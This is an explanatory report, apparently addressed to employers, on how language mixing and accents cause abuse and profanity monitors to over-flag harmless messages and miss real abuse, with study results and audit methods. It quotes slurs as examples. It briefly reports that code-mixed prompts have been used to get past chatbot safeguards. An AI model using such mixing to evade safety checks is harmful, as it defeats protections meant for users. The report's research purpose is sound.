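Many systems start by guessing what language a message is in. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) explain in *MaskLID* that the usual tools are trained on single-language text and give each sentence one label, so they often return only the dominant language of a mixed sentence. Their method finds the dominant language, removes the words that fit it, and labels what is left. For example, removing the Turkish from a mostly Turkish sentence leaves words such as "deadline", "crash" and "walking", and the software can then identify English as well.

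In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) tested how often language identification tools detect exactly the right languages in mixed sentences. The sentences came from social media and transcribed conversations in eight language pairs.

| Method | Mixed sentences identified correctly | Single-language sentences identified correctly |
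|---|---|---|
| One label per sentence | 0% | 97% |
| Always two labels | 20% | 0% |
| Every language with a probability above 10% | 6% | 95% |
| MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| New method, balanced settings | 54% | 88% |
| New method, set for mixed text | 67% | 4% |

Even the balanced version of the new method gets nearly half of the mixed sentences wrong, partly because the second language often takes up little of the sentence. In the Spanish–English data it averaged 11 characters, compared with 41 for the main language, though a passage that short can still contain an insult. The tools are also much worse at identifying the language of single words than of whole sentences. One popular identifier gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but 0.31 for a single word. It also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

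A wrong label matters most when it decides which classifier scores the message. Perspective once worked this way, with a separately trained model for each language. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on comments in which two or more languages each made up at least a quarter of the content. They sent each comment to the model for its main language, or to the English model if Perspective did not support that language. The AUC was 0.72 on mixed comments from Perspective's own traffic and 0.97 on English ones. A new model that handled all languages together averaged 0.92 across 12 languages and scored 0.90 on the mixed comments.

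The comparison favours the new model, because its developers trained it on comments from the same source and Perspective did not support all the languages in the test. Still, the small drop from 0.92 to 0.90 suggests that mixed text need not be much harder for a model that doesn't have to choose a language first. An employer should ask the vendor whether a language label selects the classifier, the word list or the minimum message length. Microsoft's documentation is unclear on this.

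### Unfamiliar spellings and blended words

Most language models split rare words into shorter pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) gives the example of "likhna", Hindi for "to write". Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google released in 2018, splits it into "li", "kh" and "na", none of which relates to writing. Romanised Hindi also has no standard spelling, so "shukriya" ("thank you") may also appear as "shukria".

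The paper treats splitting words into pieces as an advantage, because two spellings of the same word share some pieces. In their survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) instead warn that varied spellings make splitting harder. Shared pieces help only if the model has seen enough similar words to learn what the pieces mean. A word list that matches terms exactly can't use shared pieces at all, so it needs every spelling of the Hindi insult "chutiya", including "chutia" and "chootiya".

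In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) measured how well models connect mixed text to its meaning. They collected 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and a romanised Hindi–English mix. Given an English sentence, mBERT had to find its counterpart among 11 candidates. It chose the right Hindi sentence 72.3% of the time but the right mixed one only 55.7% of the time. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time. All the models they examined gave English words more weight than Hindi words when processing a mixed sentence.

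Splitting words into pieces may not be the main cause of such errors. *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested how accurately models sent customer-support messages to the right department. Across 12 languages, the number of pieces a model split the text into was only weakly related to its accuracy. An auditor should not assume that a model handles a language poorly just because it splits the words into many pieces.

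Speakers also combine two languages inside one word. Tamil speakers add Tamil endings to English words, and German speakers build compounds with English parts. In *Word-Level Detection of Code-Mixed Hate Speech with Multilingual Domain Transfer*, Niederreiter and Gromann (2025) found German rap lyrics containing "Muschibattle" ("pussy battle") and "blowt", a German verb form of "blow" in its sexual sense. A list containing "Muschi" and "blow" would miss both of these words if it matched only whole words.

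### Harmless words that look like slurs

"Start without me, j'ai du retard" means the writer is running late. "Retard" is the ordinary French word for a delay, but it is also an English slur against people with intellectual disabilities. In Swedish, "slut" means "finished", so "Mötet är slut, call me when you're free" means only that the meeting is over.

An exact-match list that contains either English word will flag these messages. If a message is entirely in French, the software can use the language label to leave out the English list. It can't do this for a mixed message, because the employer needs the English list for the rest of the sentence. A classifier that uses context is more likely to classify mixed messages correctly, but the English words around "retard" are evidence for the English meaning.

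There is little research on how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021). They searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for local words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. The list for Jamaica included "pickney", which means "child" but resembles an old slur for Black children, and "dung", which means "down" in Jamaican Creole and manure in standard English. However, other words in the same tweets could have caused the high scores, so the list does not prove that these two did.

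An employer can check for such collisions with a substitution test. If the monitor flags "Start without me, j'ai du retard" but not "Start without me, j'arrive plus tard" (I'll be there later), the word "retard" is the likely cause. Bilingual staff can suggest words to test, probably including some that a vendor would not think of.

### Profanity that the monitor recognises in only one language

Ghosh and colleagues also found the opposite failure. In 2021, Perspective gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a toxicity score of 0.97, but the score fell to 0.10 when they replaced the first word with its Hindi equivalent, "Madarchod". The rest of the sentence was still in English, so the monitor missed abuse in a message that most employers would consider to be in a supported language. "You are a Tamilian!", a harmless reference to someone's origin, scored 0.74, much higher than the sentence with the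 Hindi swear word, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

Those scores are for an old version of Perspective. In December 2021 Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind Perspective, launched the new model for ten more languages, and in Lees and colleagues' tests it had an AUC of 0.97 on romanised Hindi comments. But the launch did not change the models for languages Perspective already supported, so a mostly English message with one Hindi swear word would presumably still have gone to the old English model.

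The same gap appears in more recent results for Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran it on two collections of Hindi–English posts. They also ran a model trained on abuse in Indian languages and a fixed set of rules and word lists on the same posts.

| System | Abusive posts with English profanity caught | Abusive posts with romanised slurs caught | Harmless slang or quoted abuse flagged |
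|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 98.5% | 6.7% | 62.8% |
| Indian-language model | 48.8% | 12.6% | 44.7% |
| Rules and word lists | 5.6% | 54.4% | 5.5% |

Detoxify caught nearly all the English swearing but only about one in 15 of the posts with romanised slurs. It also flagged most of the harmless posts in the last column, though there were only 199. The Indian-language model did little better on the slurs. The simple rules caught the most slurs, which shows that software can recognise these words if someone lists them. Chebolu and colleagues also propose ToxGate, a system that learns when to rely on each source.

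Training data in both languages can narrow the gap. Niederreiter and Gromann trained one model on German profanity and another on separate German and English examples, then tested both on mixed rap lyrics. The German-only model found 83% of the profane words and the bilingual one found 94%.

### The same content in English and in a Tamil–English mix

In their paired study, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues gave a detector the same content in different forms. They trained mBERT to recognise hate speech using English examples only, then used its scores to choose one of three actions:

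- Allow the post if the score is below 0.031.
- Send it to a reviewer if the score is between 0.031 and 0.80.
- Flag it automatically if the score is above 0.80.

They chose these thresholds on 738 clean English examples. This pair sent the fewest posts to review of any pair that allowed no more than 5% of hateful posts and flagged no more than 10% of harmless ones. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested 3,017 matched items in English, in a Tamil–English mix, and in Tamil.

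| | English | Tamil–English mix | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Posts with a different outcome from the English version | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing the languages changed the outcome for more than a quarter of the posts (95% confidence interval: 25.1% to 28.1%). The false-flag rate rose by half, and the review rate more than doubled. All three rates differed statistically significantly between English and mixed text.

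The false-flag rate alone understates the effect on harmless posts. Of the harmless posts that the system allowed in English, it sent 34% to review in the mixed version and automatically flagged 1.5%. The published rates imply that the share of harmless posts that passed with neither a flag nor a review fell from about 77% in English to about 50% in the mixed version. A monitor like Microsoft's normally sends its matches to a reviewer, so a person would see about half of the harmless mixed posts.

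The detector missed a smaller share of hateful posts because more scores landed in the middle range, which sent more posts to reviewers. It did not become better at recognising hate. The same rates imply that the share of hateful posts it flagged automatically also fell, from about 85% to 80%. Catching the abuse in the posts sent for review would depend on the reviewer, who might not read Tamil.

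In one pair, the system falsely flagged a harmless statement when it mixed Tamil and English. The English version, "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", went to review. The system flagged the mixed version, "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa", which means that there is no problem at all with being Muslim. Its only English words are "Muslim" and "problem", while the word that negates the sentence, "illa", is Tamil. A model that gives English words more weight, as Mazumder and colleagues found with Hindi–English text, could easily misclassify the sentence by giving the negation too little weight. The study does not establish why the score rose, but an auditor can test this explanation by moving the negation into English.

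Mixing languages sometimes made the system more accurate. It allowed "Asians are cunning and lie a lot" in English but flagged the mixed version, "Asian-nga romba cunning-ah irukkanga" (Asians are very cunning).

The choice of detector changed the results far more than the averages for mBERT suggest. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tested HateBERT and MetaHateBERT, two models built on English BERT, without training them further, and again set the thresholds on clean English text.

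| Detector | Harmless posts flagged, English → mix | Hateful posts allowed, English → mix | Review rate, English → mix | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 6.9% → 10.4% | 4.0% → 1.1% | 13.8% → 29.7% | 26.5% |
| MetaHateBERT | 2.9% → 43.6% | 4.5% → 1.4% | 46.3% → 44.3% | 60.8% |
| HateBERT | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 0% |

Of the two usable detectors, MetaHateBERT had the lower false-flag rate in English but by far the higher one in mixed text. Its review rate hardly changed, so an employer that tracked only the reviewers' workload would not have noticed the problem. HateBERT had a perfect flip rate and no automatic errors because it sent every post to review.

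These figures should not serve as estimates for a real office. Software wrote both the English originals, which are statements about 34 identity groups, and the mixed versions, which cover a single language pair. Toxicity classifiers are often sensitive to the names of groups, so code-switching might raise the false-flag rate less for messages about pallets and shift swaps. At the lower threshold of 0.031, a slight rise in a harmless post's score could send it to review. The detectors are also old by late-2026 standards, and a monitor trained on mixed text might behave differently.

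Some of the rewrites may also have changed which label was correct. "People with mental health problems are a great source of entertainment" became a sentence that roughly means "people with mental health issues will be fun". It kept the label "hateful", although it is much milder. Errors like this make the small changes in the table harder to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain MetaHateBERT's 41-point rise in false flags.

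### Other language pairs and newer models

Results for other language pairs are also mixed. In *Offensive Content Detection Via Synthetic Code-Switched Text*, Salaam, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2022) asked bilingual people to rewrite offensive English posts as a mix of English and Spanish, French or German. A list of offensive words in all four languages had F1 scores of 0.67 on the English-Spanish posts and 0.66 on the English-French posts, compared with 0.59 and 0.53 for a multilingual model trained on synthetic code-switched text. On the English-German posts, the model scored higher, with 0.58 compared with 0.37 for the list.

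The examples also show that good test sentences are hard to write. In one, "This little fake ass meeting is making me anxious" became "This little fake culo meeting is making me anxious". "Ass" only adds emphasis in the English version, but "culo" literally means the body part, and few bilingual speakers would use it there. The sentence is labeled "offensive" even though it insults a meeting rather than a person. Another example is listed as English–French but switches into Spanish.

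Khan and Kumar K S's support messages are closer to workplace text. Their 156 mixed messages combine English with Spanish, romanised Hindi, or Arabic written in Latin letters and digits. An English model sent 85% of them to the right department, compared with 79% for a multilingual model, a difference that could be due to chance. On messages in 12 languages other than English, the English model was right 61% of the time and the multilingual model 77%. The models' results in separate languages therefore did not predict their results on mixed text.

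The English model may have done well because a single English word such as "refund" can be enough to choose a department. Detecting abuse is different because the worst word in a message may not be in English. A language model wrote all the messages, so they may also be tidier than real ones.

Little of the evidence on newer language models concerns moderation. In Khan and Kumar K S's study, Qwen3.8-27B wrote messages for particular departments and then classified them without seeing its original labels. It chose the intended department for 88% of the mixed messages and 91% of the single-language ones. The overall difference was small, but the results ranged from 58 of 60 for Hindi–English to 47 of 60 for Spanish–English. Some of the messages it assigned to a different department may have been ambiguous.

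Niederreiter and Gromann asked three large language models to mark every profane word in 131 lines of German rap and in 150 sentences from several sources, many of them mixing languages.

| Model | Rap: marked words that were profane | Rap: profane words found | Other sentences: marked words that were profane | Other sentences: profane words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 67% | 61% | 57% |
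| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 45% | 72% | 39% |
| Mistral Large | 96% | 70% | 50% | 75% |

DeepSeek-V3 marked no harmless words in the rap lyrics but missed more than half of the profanity. Mistral Large found the most profane words in both sets, but half of the words it marked in the second set were harmless. Errors in marking words don't translate directly into errors in flagging messages. In one lyric, GPT-4o correctly marked "motherfucker" but also marked the three harmless German words after it ("want to earn big"). A monitor looking for profanity would still have been right to flag that line. All three models are at least a year and a half old, so an employer should test its own monitor instead of relying on these figures.

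Two other findings suggest that mixing languages can affect large language models in less obvious ways. *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs* (Ducel, Névéol and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 84,000 pairs of texts that three models generated from mixed and single-language prompts in Hindi–English and Spanish–English. About half of the pairs differed in meaning, and a quarter had the potential to harm Indian or Hispanic people. This is a reason to check the explanations that some monitors now write, although generating text is a different task from flagging it. Gupta and colleagues report that people have used code-mixed requests to get around chatbot safeguards developed with English data, so mixing can hide harmful content from systems that catch it in English.

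### When mixing raises false flags and when it hides abuse

The direction of the error depends on which part of the message the monitor misinterprets:

| Feature of the message | Likely error |
|---|---|
| A harmless word in one language matches a slur in the other | False flag |
| A sensitive word is in the language the monitor knows best, and the word that negates it is in the other | False flag |
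| The mixture raises a harmless message's score slightly, and the threshold is low | Unnecessary review or false flag |
| The slur or threat is in the language the monitor knows less well | Missed abuse |
| The language label selects a classifier or minimum length that excludes the abusive part | Missed abuse |
| The abusive word has an unusual spelling or an ending from the other language | Missed abuse |

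A single monitor can both miss abuse and flag harmless messages. Detoxify missed most romanised slurs and flagged most of the harmless slang, while mBERT flagged more harmless posts in the Tamil–English mix and missed fewer hateful ones. An auditor who assumes that mixed text always causes false flags might raise the threshold, which would leave even more Hindi abuse undetected. Lowering the threshold on the assumption that mixing always hides abuse would send still more harmless messages to review.

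To find out which error a monitor makes, the test should vary the language of the words that matter most. For Spanish and English, a small set might look like this:

| | Key words in English | Key words in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Termina el reporte hoy, you useless idiot | Finish the report today, idiota inútil |
| Harmless | El escáner is useless, no lee nada | The scanner es inútil, it won't read anything |

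Bilingual workers should write many code-switched test sentences the way they would normally type them, including some with a negation in the other language. The auditor should report results for each language's word separately, as well as the total. Suppose a monitor flags every message containing "useless" and none containing "inútil". If each word appears in half of the abusive messages and half of the harmless ones, the false-flag and miss rates are both 50% overall, which looks like random guessing. The separate results show that the monitor flags every harmless message containing the English word and misses every abusive message containing the Spanish one.

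## Checking speech transcription

A monitor usually classifies the transcript of a call, so even a perfect classifier will flag a swear word that the transcription software inserted by mistake. The software can also leave abuse out of the transcript. An employer that monitors calls therefore needs to test both the transcription and the classifier in every language and dialect its workers speak.

### How a transcript goes wrong

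Transcription systems most often make errors by substituting a wrong word for the right one. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), which tested one open-source system on young British men, found that substitutions made up about 60% of errors. Around half of them affected content words, such as nouns and verbs, which carry most of the meaning. Accent can make particular substitutions more likely. Spanish has one vowel where English has two, so some Spanish speakers pronounce "sheet" and "shit" almost alike, and a system can transcribe a request for the rota sheet as profanity.

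Some transcription software picks one language for a mixed sentence and translates the rest into it. In much of Latin America "gordo" (literally "fat") is an affectionate nickname, so "Gracias, gordo, I'll call you back" is friendly. A transcript that reads "Thanks, fatty, I'll call you back" looks like an insult about a colleague's body.

Dropped words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If the software leaves out "not" in "She's not stupid, es nueva" (she's new), a defence of a colleague becomes an insult. Dropping an insult can also hide real abuse. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested eleven systems on speech that mixes English with Yoruba, a Nigerian language. In the eight that did not regularly add text of their own, dropped words made up 17% to 27% of the errors.

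Transcription software can also produce text when nobody has spoken. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, found that children's videos with no speech had been given transcripts, and some of the invented text was hateful. Newer systems built on language models can fail in other ways. In Okocha and Grant's test, Qwen2-Audio copied part of its instructions into 32% of its transcripts.

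### Word error rate and a single swear word

The standard measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate (WER). The tester lines up the transcript with the words the person actually said, then counts the words that the software substituted (S), dropped (D) or inserted (I). With N as the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a worker says, "Oye, can you send me the sheet de los turnos before lunch" (hey, can you send me the shift sheet before lunch). The sentence has 12 words. Two systems transcribe it:

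| Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oye, can you send me the shit de los turnos before lunch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 ÷ 12 = 8% |
| Oye, can you send me a sheet de turno before the lunch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 ÷ 12 = 33% |

The first system has a quarter of the second's error rate, but only its transcript would trigger a profanity rule. In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) object to WER because it counts every wrong word equally, whatever the consequences.

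The problem is worse in a long call. If an agent speaks 1,500 words and the word error rate is 2%, the transcript contains about 30 errors. One false swear word adds only 0.07 percentage points to the rate, so a vendor could report excellent accuracy for a system that regularly and wrongly transcribes agents as swearing at customers.

### Mixed-language requests at work

The evidence closest to workplace speech comes from *CoSE-E* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight transcription systems on 1,212 mixed-language requests to HR and IT support. A language model wrote the requests by combining English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. ElevenLabs software read them aloud, and linguists fluent in each language removed unnatural sentences and mispronunciations. The systems received no information about which languages to expect.

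Besides WER, the researchers measured how often errors changed the meaning. A language model answered three questions about each request, first from the correct text and then from the transcript. The answer error rate is the share of answers that differed between the two. Each cell below gives the WER, then the answer error rate, in per cent.

| System | Spanish | French | Canadian French | German | Mandarin |
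|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 2.2 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 5.1 | 4.1 / 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.1 | 7.3 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 / 3.1 | 4.0 / 5.4 | 5.5 / 4.3 | 4.6 / 2.3 | 9.0 / 5.9 |
| AssemblyAI | 2.9 / 3.3 | 3.9 / 6.2 | 5.2 / 3.4 | 4.8 / 2.3 | 9.3 / 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.2 / 2.7 | 6.1 / 5.5 | 7.1 / 6.2 | 6.3 / 3.3 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| Nova-3 (Deepgram) | 4.2 / 8.8 | 5.2 / 6.5 | 7.2 / 8.0 | 6.9 / 7.1 | – |
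| Voxtral | 4.9 / 3.6 | 6.0 / 6.8 | 5.9 / 7.4 | 8.1 / 2.7 | – |
| Parakeet | 11.7 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 8.4 | 9.9 / 6.9 | 5.4 / 3.9 | – |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 16.1 / 7.3 | 43.4 / 11.1 | 53.5 / 8.9 | 61.5 / 9.2 | 149.4 / 51.5 |

Scribe, the most accurate system on the European pairs, had a WER of 2% to 4%, but 38% to 56% of its transcripts for those pairs contained at least one error.

Whisper did far worse because it selected a single language and translated the rest of the request into English. Its word error rate for Mandarin exceeds 100% because inserted words count as errors but not as words spoken. In the European language pairs, the translations mostly kept the meaning. With German, 62% of words were wrong but only 9% of answers changed. That may be good enough for a help desk, but translation replaces the exact words that a profanity rule depends on.

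The answer error rate doesn't measure false profanity either. If the software turned "my new laptop won't connect" into "my fucking laptop won't connect", a question about which device had failed would still get the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from mixing languages. They compared each mixed request with the same request entirely in English and entirely in the other language. Leaving out Whisper, this gave 62 comparisons across systems and languages. The difference in WER was statistically significant in 39 of them, and in 38 of those the mixed version had more errors. For the three best systems, the increase was at most about 4 percentage points on the European language pairs. For Parakeet, it reached 10 points when they compared mixed Spanish and English with English alone.

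French speakers had the most consistent disadvantage. Mixing languages made a significant difference to the word error rate in 23 of 28 comparisons for the two varieties of French, but in only 3 of 14 for Spanish.

The effect on meaning was smaller. The answer error rate rose significantly in eight of the 62 comparisons and fell significantly in one. All eight increases were relative to English alone. By this measure, a worker who mixes French and English is sometimes worse off than a colleague who speaks only English, but not measurably worse off than one who speaks only French.

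The systems may have done worse on mixed-language requests partly because they were told the language only for single-language requests. The recordings had no phone-line distortion, hesitation or background noise, so Gupta and colleagues expect worse results in real use. Scribe may have had an advantage because the company that makes it also made the voices in the recordings.

### Real speakers and a less-supported language

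Okocha and Grant's test used recordings of people instead of synthetic voices, and the results were much worse. On 2,000 short English–Yoruba utterances, the best system had a word error rate of 66%. The eight better-performing systems got 33% to 46% of the English words wrong and at least 96% of the Yoruba ones.

The errors clustered where speakers changed language. The systems missed 95% to 100% of the first Yoruba words after a switch into Yoruba, and 40% to 53% of the first English words after a switch back. Letting Whisper detect the language, instead of setting it to English, reduced its error rate on Yoruba words only from 98.9% to 96.6% and raised its error rate on English words from 36.8% to 46.0%.

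The two studies differ in their speakers, languages and systems, so the gap between 2% and 66% doesn't measure the effect of any one of these. A lack of Yoruba training data must explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the systems also got at least a third of the English words wrong.

The monitor's classifier would therefore almost never receive abuse in Yoruba in a recognisable form. Harmless Yoruba could also be transcribed as unrelated English words, any of which might match a banned one. In one harmless example, the system Parakeet transcribed "mo love airports, but mo hate flying" ("mo" means "I") as "Molov Airport Bomo eight flying".

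Research covers few of the language pairs that employers will meet. *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Agro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 127 papers and found that about 76% dealt with three pairs: English with Mandarin, Hindi or Arabic. Its list of public datasets has none for Tagalog and English, so a hospital with Filipino nurses would probably have to make its own recordings.

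### African American English and other accents

The best-known study of race and transcription, by Koenecke and others (2020), tested systems from five companies, which *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) lists as Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The word error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English, according to Mojarad and Tang's *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that pronunciation contributed more than vocabulary or grammar.

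Two more recent studies show that the gap varies greatly between products. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared how systems from around 2022 transcribed speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine downloadable models on a different set of recordings, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

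| Study | System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Sociophonetic Analysis* | Apple | 24% | 14% |
| | Google | 26% | 16% |
| | IBM | 21% | 21% |
| | Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* | Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| | Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate of these three models for both groups, but its rate for Black speakers was three times its rate for white speakers. An employer that switched from Whisper to Qwen3-ASR would reduce errors for both groups but widen the gap between them. These comparisons are by race, and not every Black speaker in the recordings will have used AAE.

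Mojarad and Tang studied how two features of African American English (AAE) affect transcription, using 10,036 stretches of recorded interviews with 223 AAE speakers. The features were shortening a consonant cluster at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than shortening a cluster did, which mainly affected the shortened word. When both features occurred together, the combined effect was the sum of their separate effects.

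The larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. All five systems were small or fairly old, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

A single mistranscribed word can create a false flag. Ramesh and colleagues found "craft" transcribed as "crap" in children's videos, and "craft" sounds closer to "crap" when its ending is shortened. No one has tested whether this error is more common for AAE speakers.

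Results for other accents give little reason to expect the gap to close by itself. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 transcription systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each dataset, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets.

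Always picking the worst accent exaggerates the gap, but the study also found that error rates for a minority accent sometimes rose sharply from one system to another, in one case by 65 points. An employer should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes transcription software, even if the new system is more accurate on average.

### Swear words that nobody said

The most direct evidence that transcription software can insert profanity no one spoke comes from Ramesh and colleagues' study of about 7,000 videos from 24 children's channels, which compared YouTube's captions with transcripts from Amazon Transcribe. In one video "beach towel" became "bitch towel", and in others "fluffy" became "fucking" and "brave" became "rape".

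Nearly one in ten videos had at least one of 16 unmistakably offensive words in its Amazon or YouTube transcript. Two people listened to 100 clips where the transcript contained one of five such words, and none of the speakers had said it. The published counts for the 16 words add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube.

Amazon's software often gave the false words high confidence scores, so hiding low-confidence words would not have removed them. Using a language model to predict the right word from the context fixed 25% to 28% of the errors at best. In about one case in six, the model's first prediction was itself an offensive word.

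Ramesh and colleagues listed second-language speakers among the likely causes of the errors, along with music, songs, baby talk and children's voices. They did not measure how much each contributed. One in ten is not a realistic estimate for calls, because adults on a headset should cause fewer errors than young children singing, and the software they tested is at least four years old.

No published study seems to measure how often transcription software inserts profanity into transcripts of workplace calls, or whether it does so more for some dialects or languages. Such errors certainly happen, and they probably affect some groups more than others because transcription error rates are higher for those groups, but the size of the difference is unknown.

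Transcription errors can also hide abuse. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two sizes of Whisper on synthetic conversations containing unsafe speech. Error rates varied with the type of unsafe content, and in some cases the smaller model's error rate was nearly three times that of the larger one. An employer that chooses a small model to save money may therefore miss more threats and insults.

### Classifiers that use the audio

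A classifier can also use the audio itself, which carries tone of voice as well as words. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether using audio reduces false flags on speech that mentions a gender, religion, ethnicity or other social group. The researchers labelled 1,954 short English and Spanish clips from MuTox, a collection of speech in 30 languages, and corrected the 21% of transcripts that contained errors.

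The main comparison was between two versions of a classifier trained on both speech and text, one that received the audio during the test and one that received only the transcript. When a clip mentioned a social group, the false-flag rate fell for the audio version and rose for the transcript version. The audio version also flagged none of the 48 clips whose toxicity the annotators could not settle, though with so few clips the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

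Detoxify, which uses only text, also had a lower false-flag rate when clips mentioned a group, so audio was not the only way to get this result. Detoxify also flagged none of the 48 unsettled clips. The audio version had the lowest overall F1 score of the four systems in the study. Its flags were more accurate, but it missed more toxic speech than the transcript version. Bell and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

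They then reran the text classifiers on the corrected transcripts. Overall accuracy improved a little, but the false-flag rate on clips that mentioned groups hardly changed. The bias therefore came from the classifiers, not from transcription errors.

This doesn't contradict the evidence of unequal transcription. Bell and colleagues measured how bias varies with whom a speaker talks about, while the transcription studies measured how errors vary with who is speaking. A monitoring system may show bias when a woman with a standard accent mentions Muslims, and may also mistranscribe a Nigerian colleague who asks about the rota.

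Both problems can affect the same monitor. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless calls even with perfect transcripts, whatever the speaker's dialect. The transcription software also puts a false swear word into 1% of Group A's calls and 3% of Group B's, and the monitor flags every such call. If the two kinds of error are independent, the false-flag rates are about 6% and 8%. Correcting the transcripts would remove the gap between the groups, but most of the false flags would remain because the classifier causes them.

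Bell and colleagues' result also comes from two languages that transcription software handles well. They warn that better transcription might help more in languages where the software makes more errors. No text classifier could do well on Yoruba until the transcripts improved.

### Testing transcription and classification separately

A tester can find out whether the transcription software or the classifier causes an error by running the same classifier on two transcripts of each recording, one from the software and one typed by a person who speaks the language or dialect.

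| Recording | Typed transcript | Software's transcript | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Not flagged | Flagged | Transcription |
| Harmless | Flagged | Flagged | Classifier |
| Abusive | Flagged | Not flagged | Transcription |
| Abusive | Not flagged | Not flagged | Classifier |

Workers should record the test sentences in their normal way of speaking, on the headsets and phone lines they use at work. Some harmless sentences should contain words that sound like profanity, such as "sheet", "beach" and "craft". The test should also include hold music and silence, to check whether the software invents text when nobody is speaking. It should include sentences that mix languages, transcribed under the language setting the employer uses. The typed transcripts must keep the dialect's grammar, since a typist who "corrects" it would make accurate software look wrong.

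Transcription errors that produce false swear words may be too rare for a small test to find. If none appear in 300 harmless recorded sentences, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, calls in which an agent speaks 100 sentences would average one false swear word each.

A cheaper check uses existing calls. The employer can take a random sample of the swear words in its transcripts and have someone listen to the recording of each one, as Ramesh and colleagues did. If agents really said 95% of the sampled words in standard English calls but only 70% of those in calls by Spanish–English speakers, a transcribed swear word is more likely to be false evidence against a Spanish–English speaker. This check finds only profanity that the software added, so the employer still needs recordings of known abuse to measure how much the software misses.

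## Reducing unequal errors

An employer that finds unequal errors can ask the vendor for a better model or change how it uses the one it has. Usually only the vendor can retrain the model, but the employer controls the word lists, the review rules, which messages are scanned, and sometimes the threshold for flagging a message.

### Better labels and debiased training

Classifiers over-flag African American English (AAE) partly because they learn from labels written by people who misread it. The most direct fix is to correct those labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared this with two methods that leave the labels unchanged. They trained the same language model on different versions of the Founta dataset of tweets.

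To correct labels, they took AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in the English typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. One relabelled tweet complained about people who text badly and ended "if I forget about yo ass". The researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and on average agreed with 84%.

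In debiased training, the main classifier trains alongside a simple model that predicts toxicity only from a tweet's probable dialect. The simple model already accounts for whatever dialect can predict, so training pushes the main classifier less toward relying on dialect. The researchers then discard the simple model. The other method, data filtering, keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that shortcuts such as dialect make the other tweets easy.

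| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

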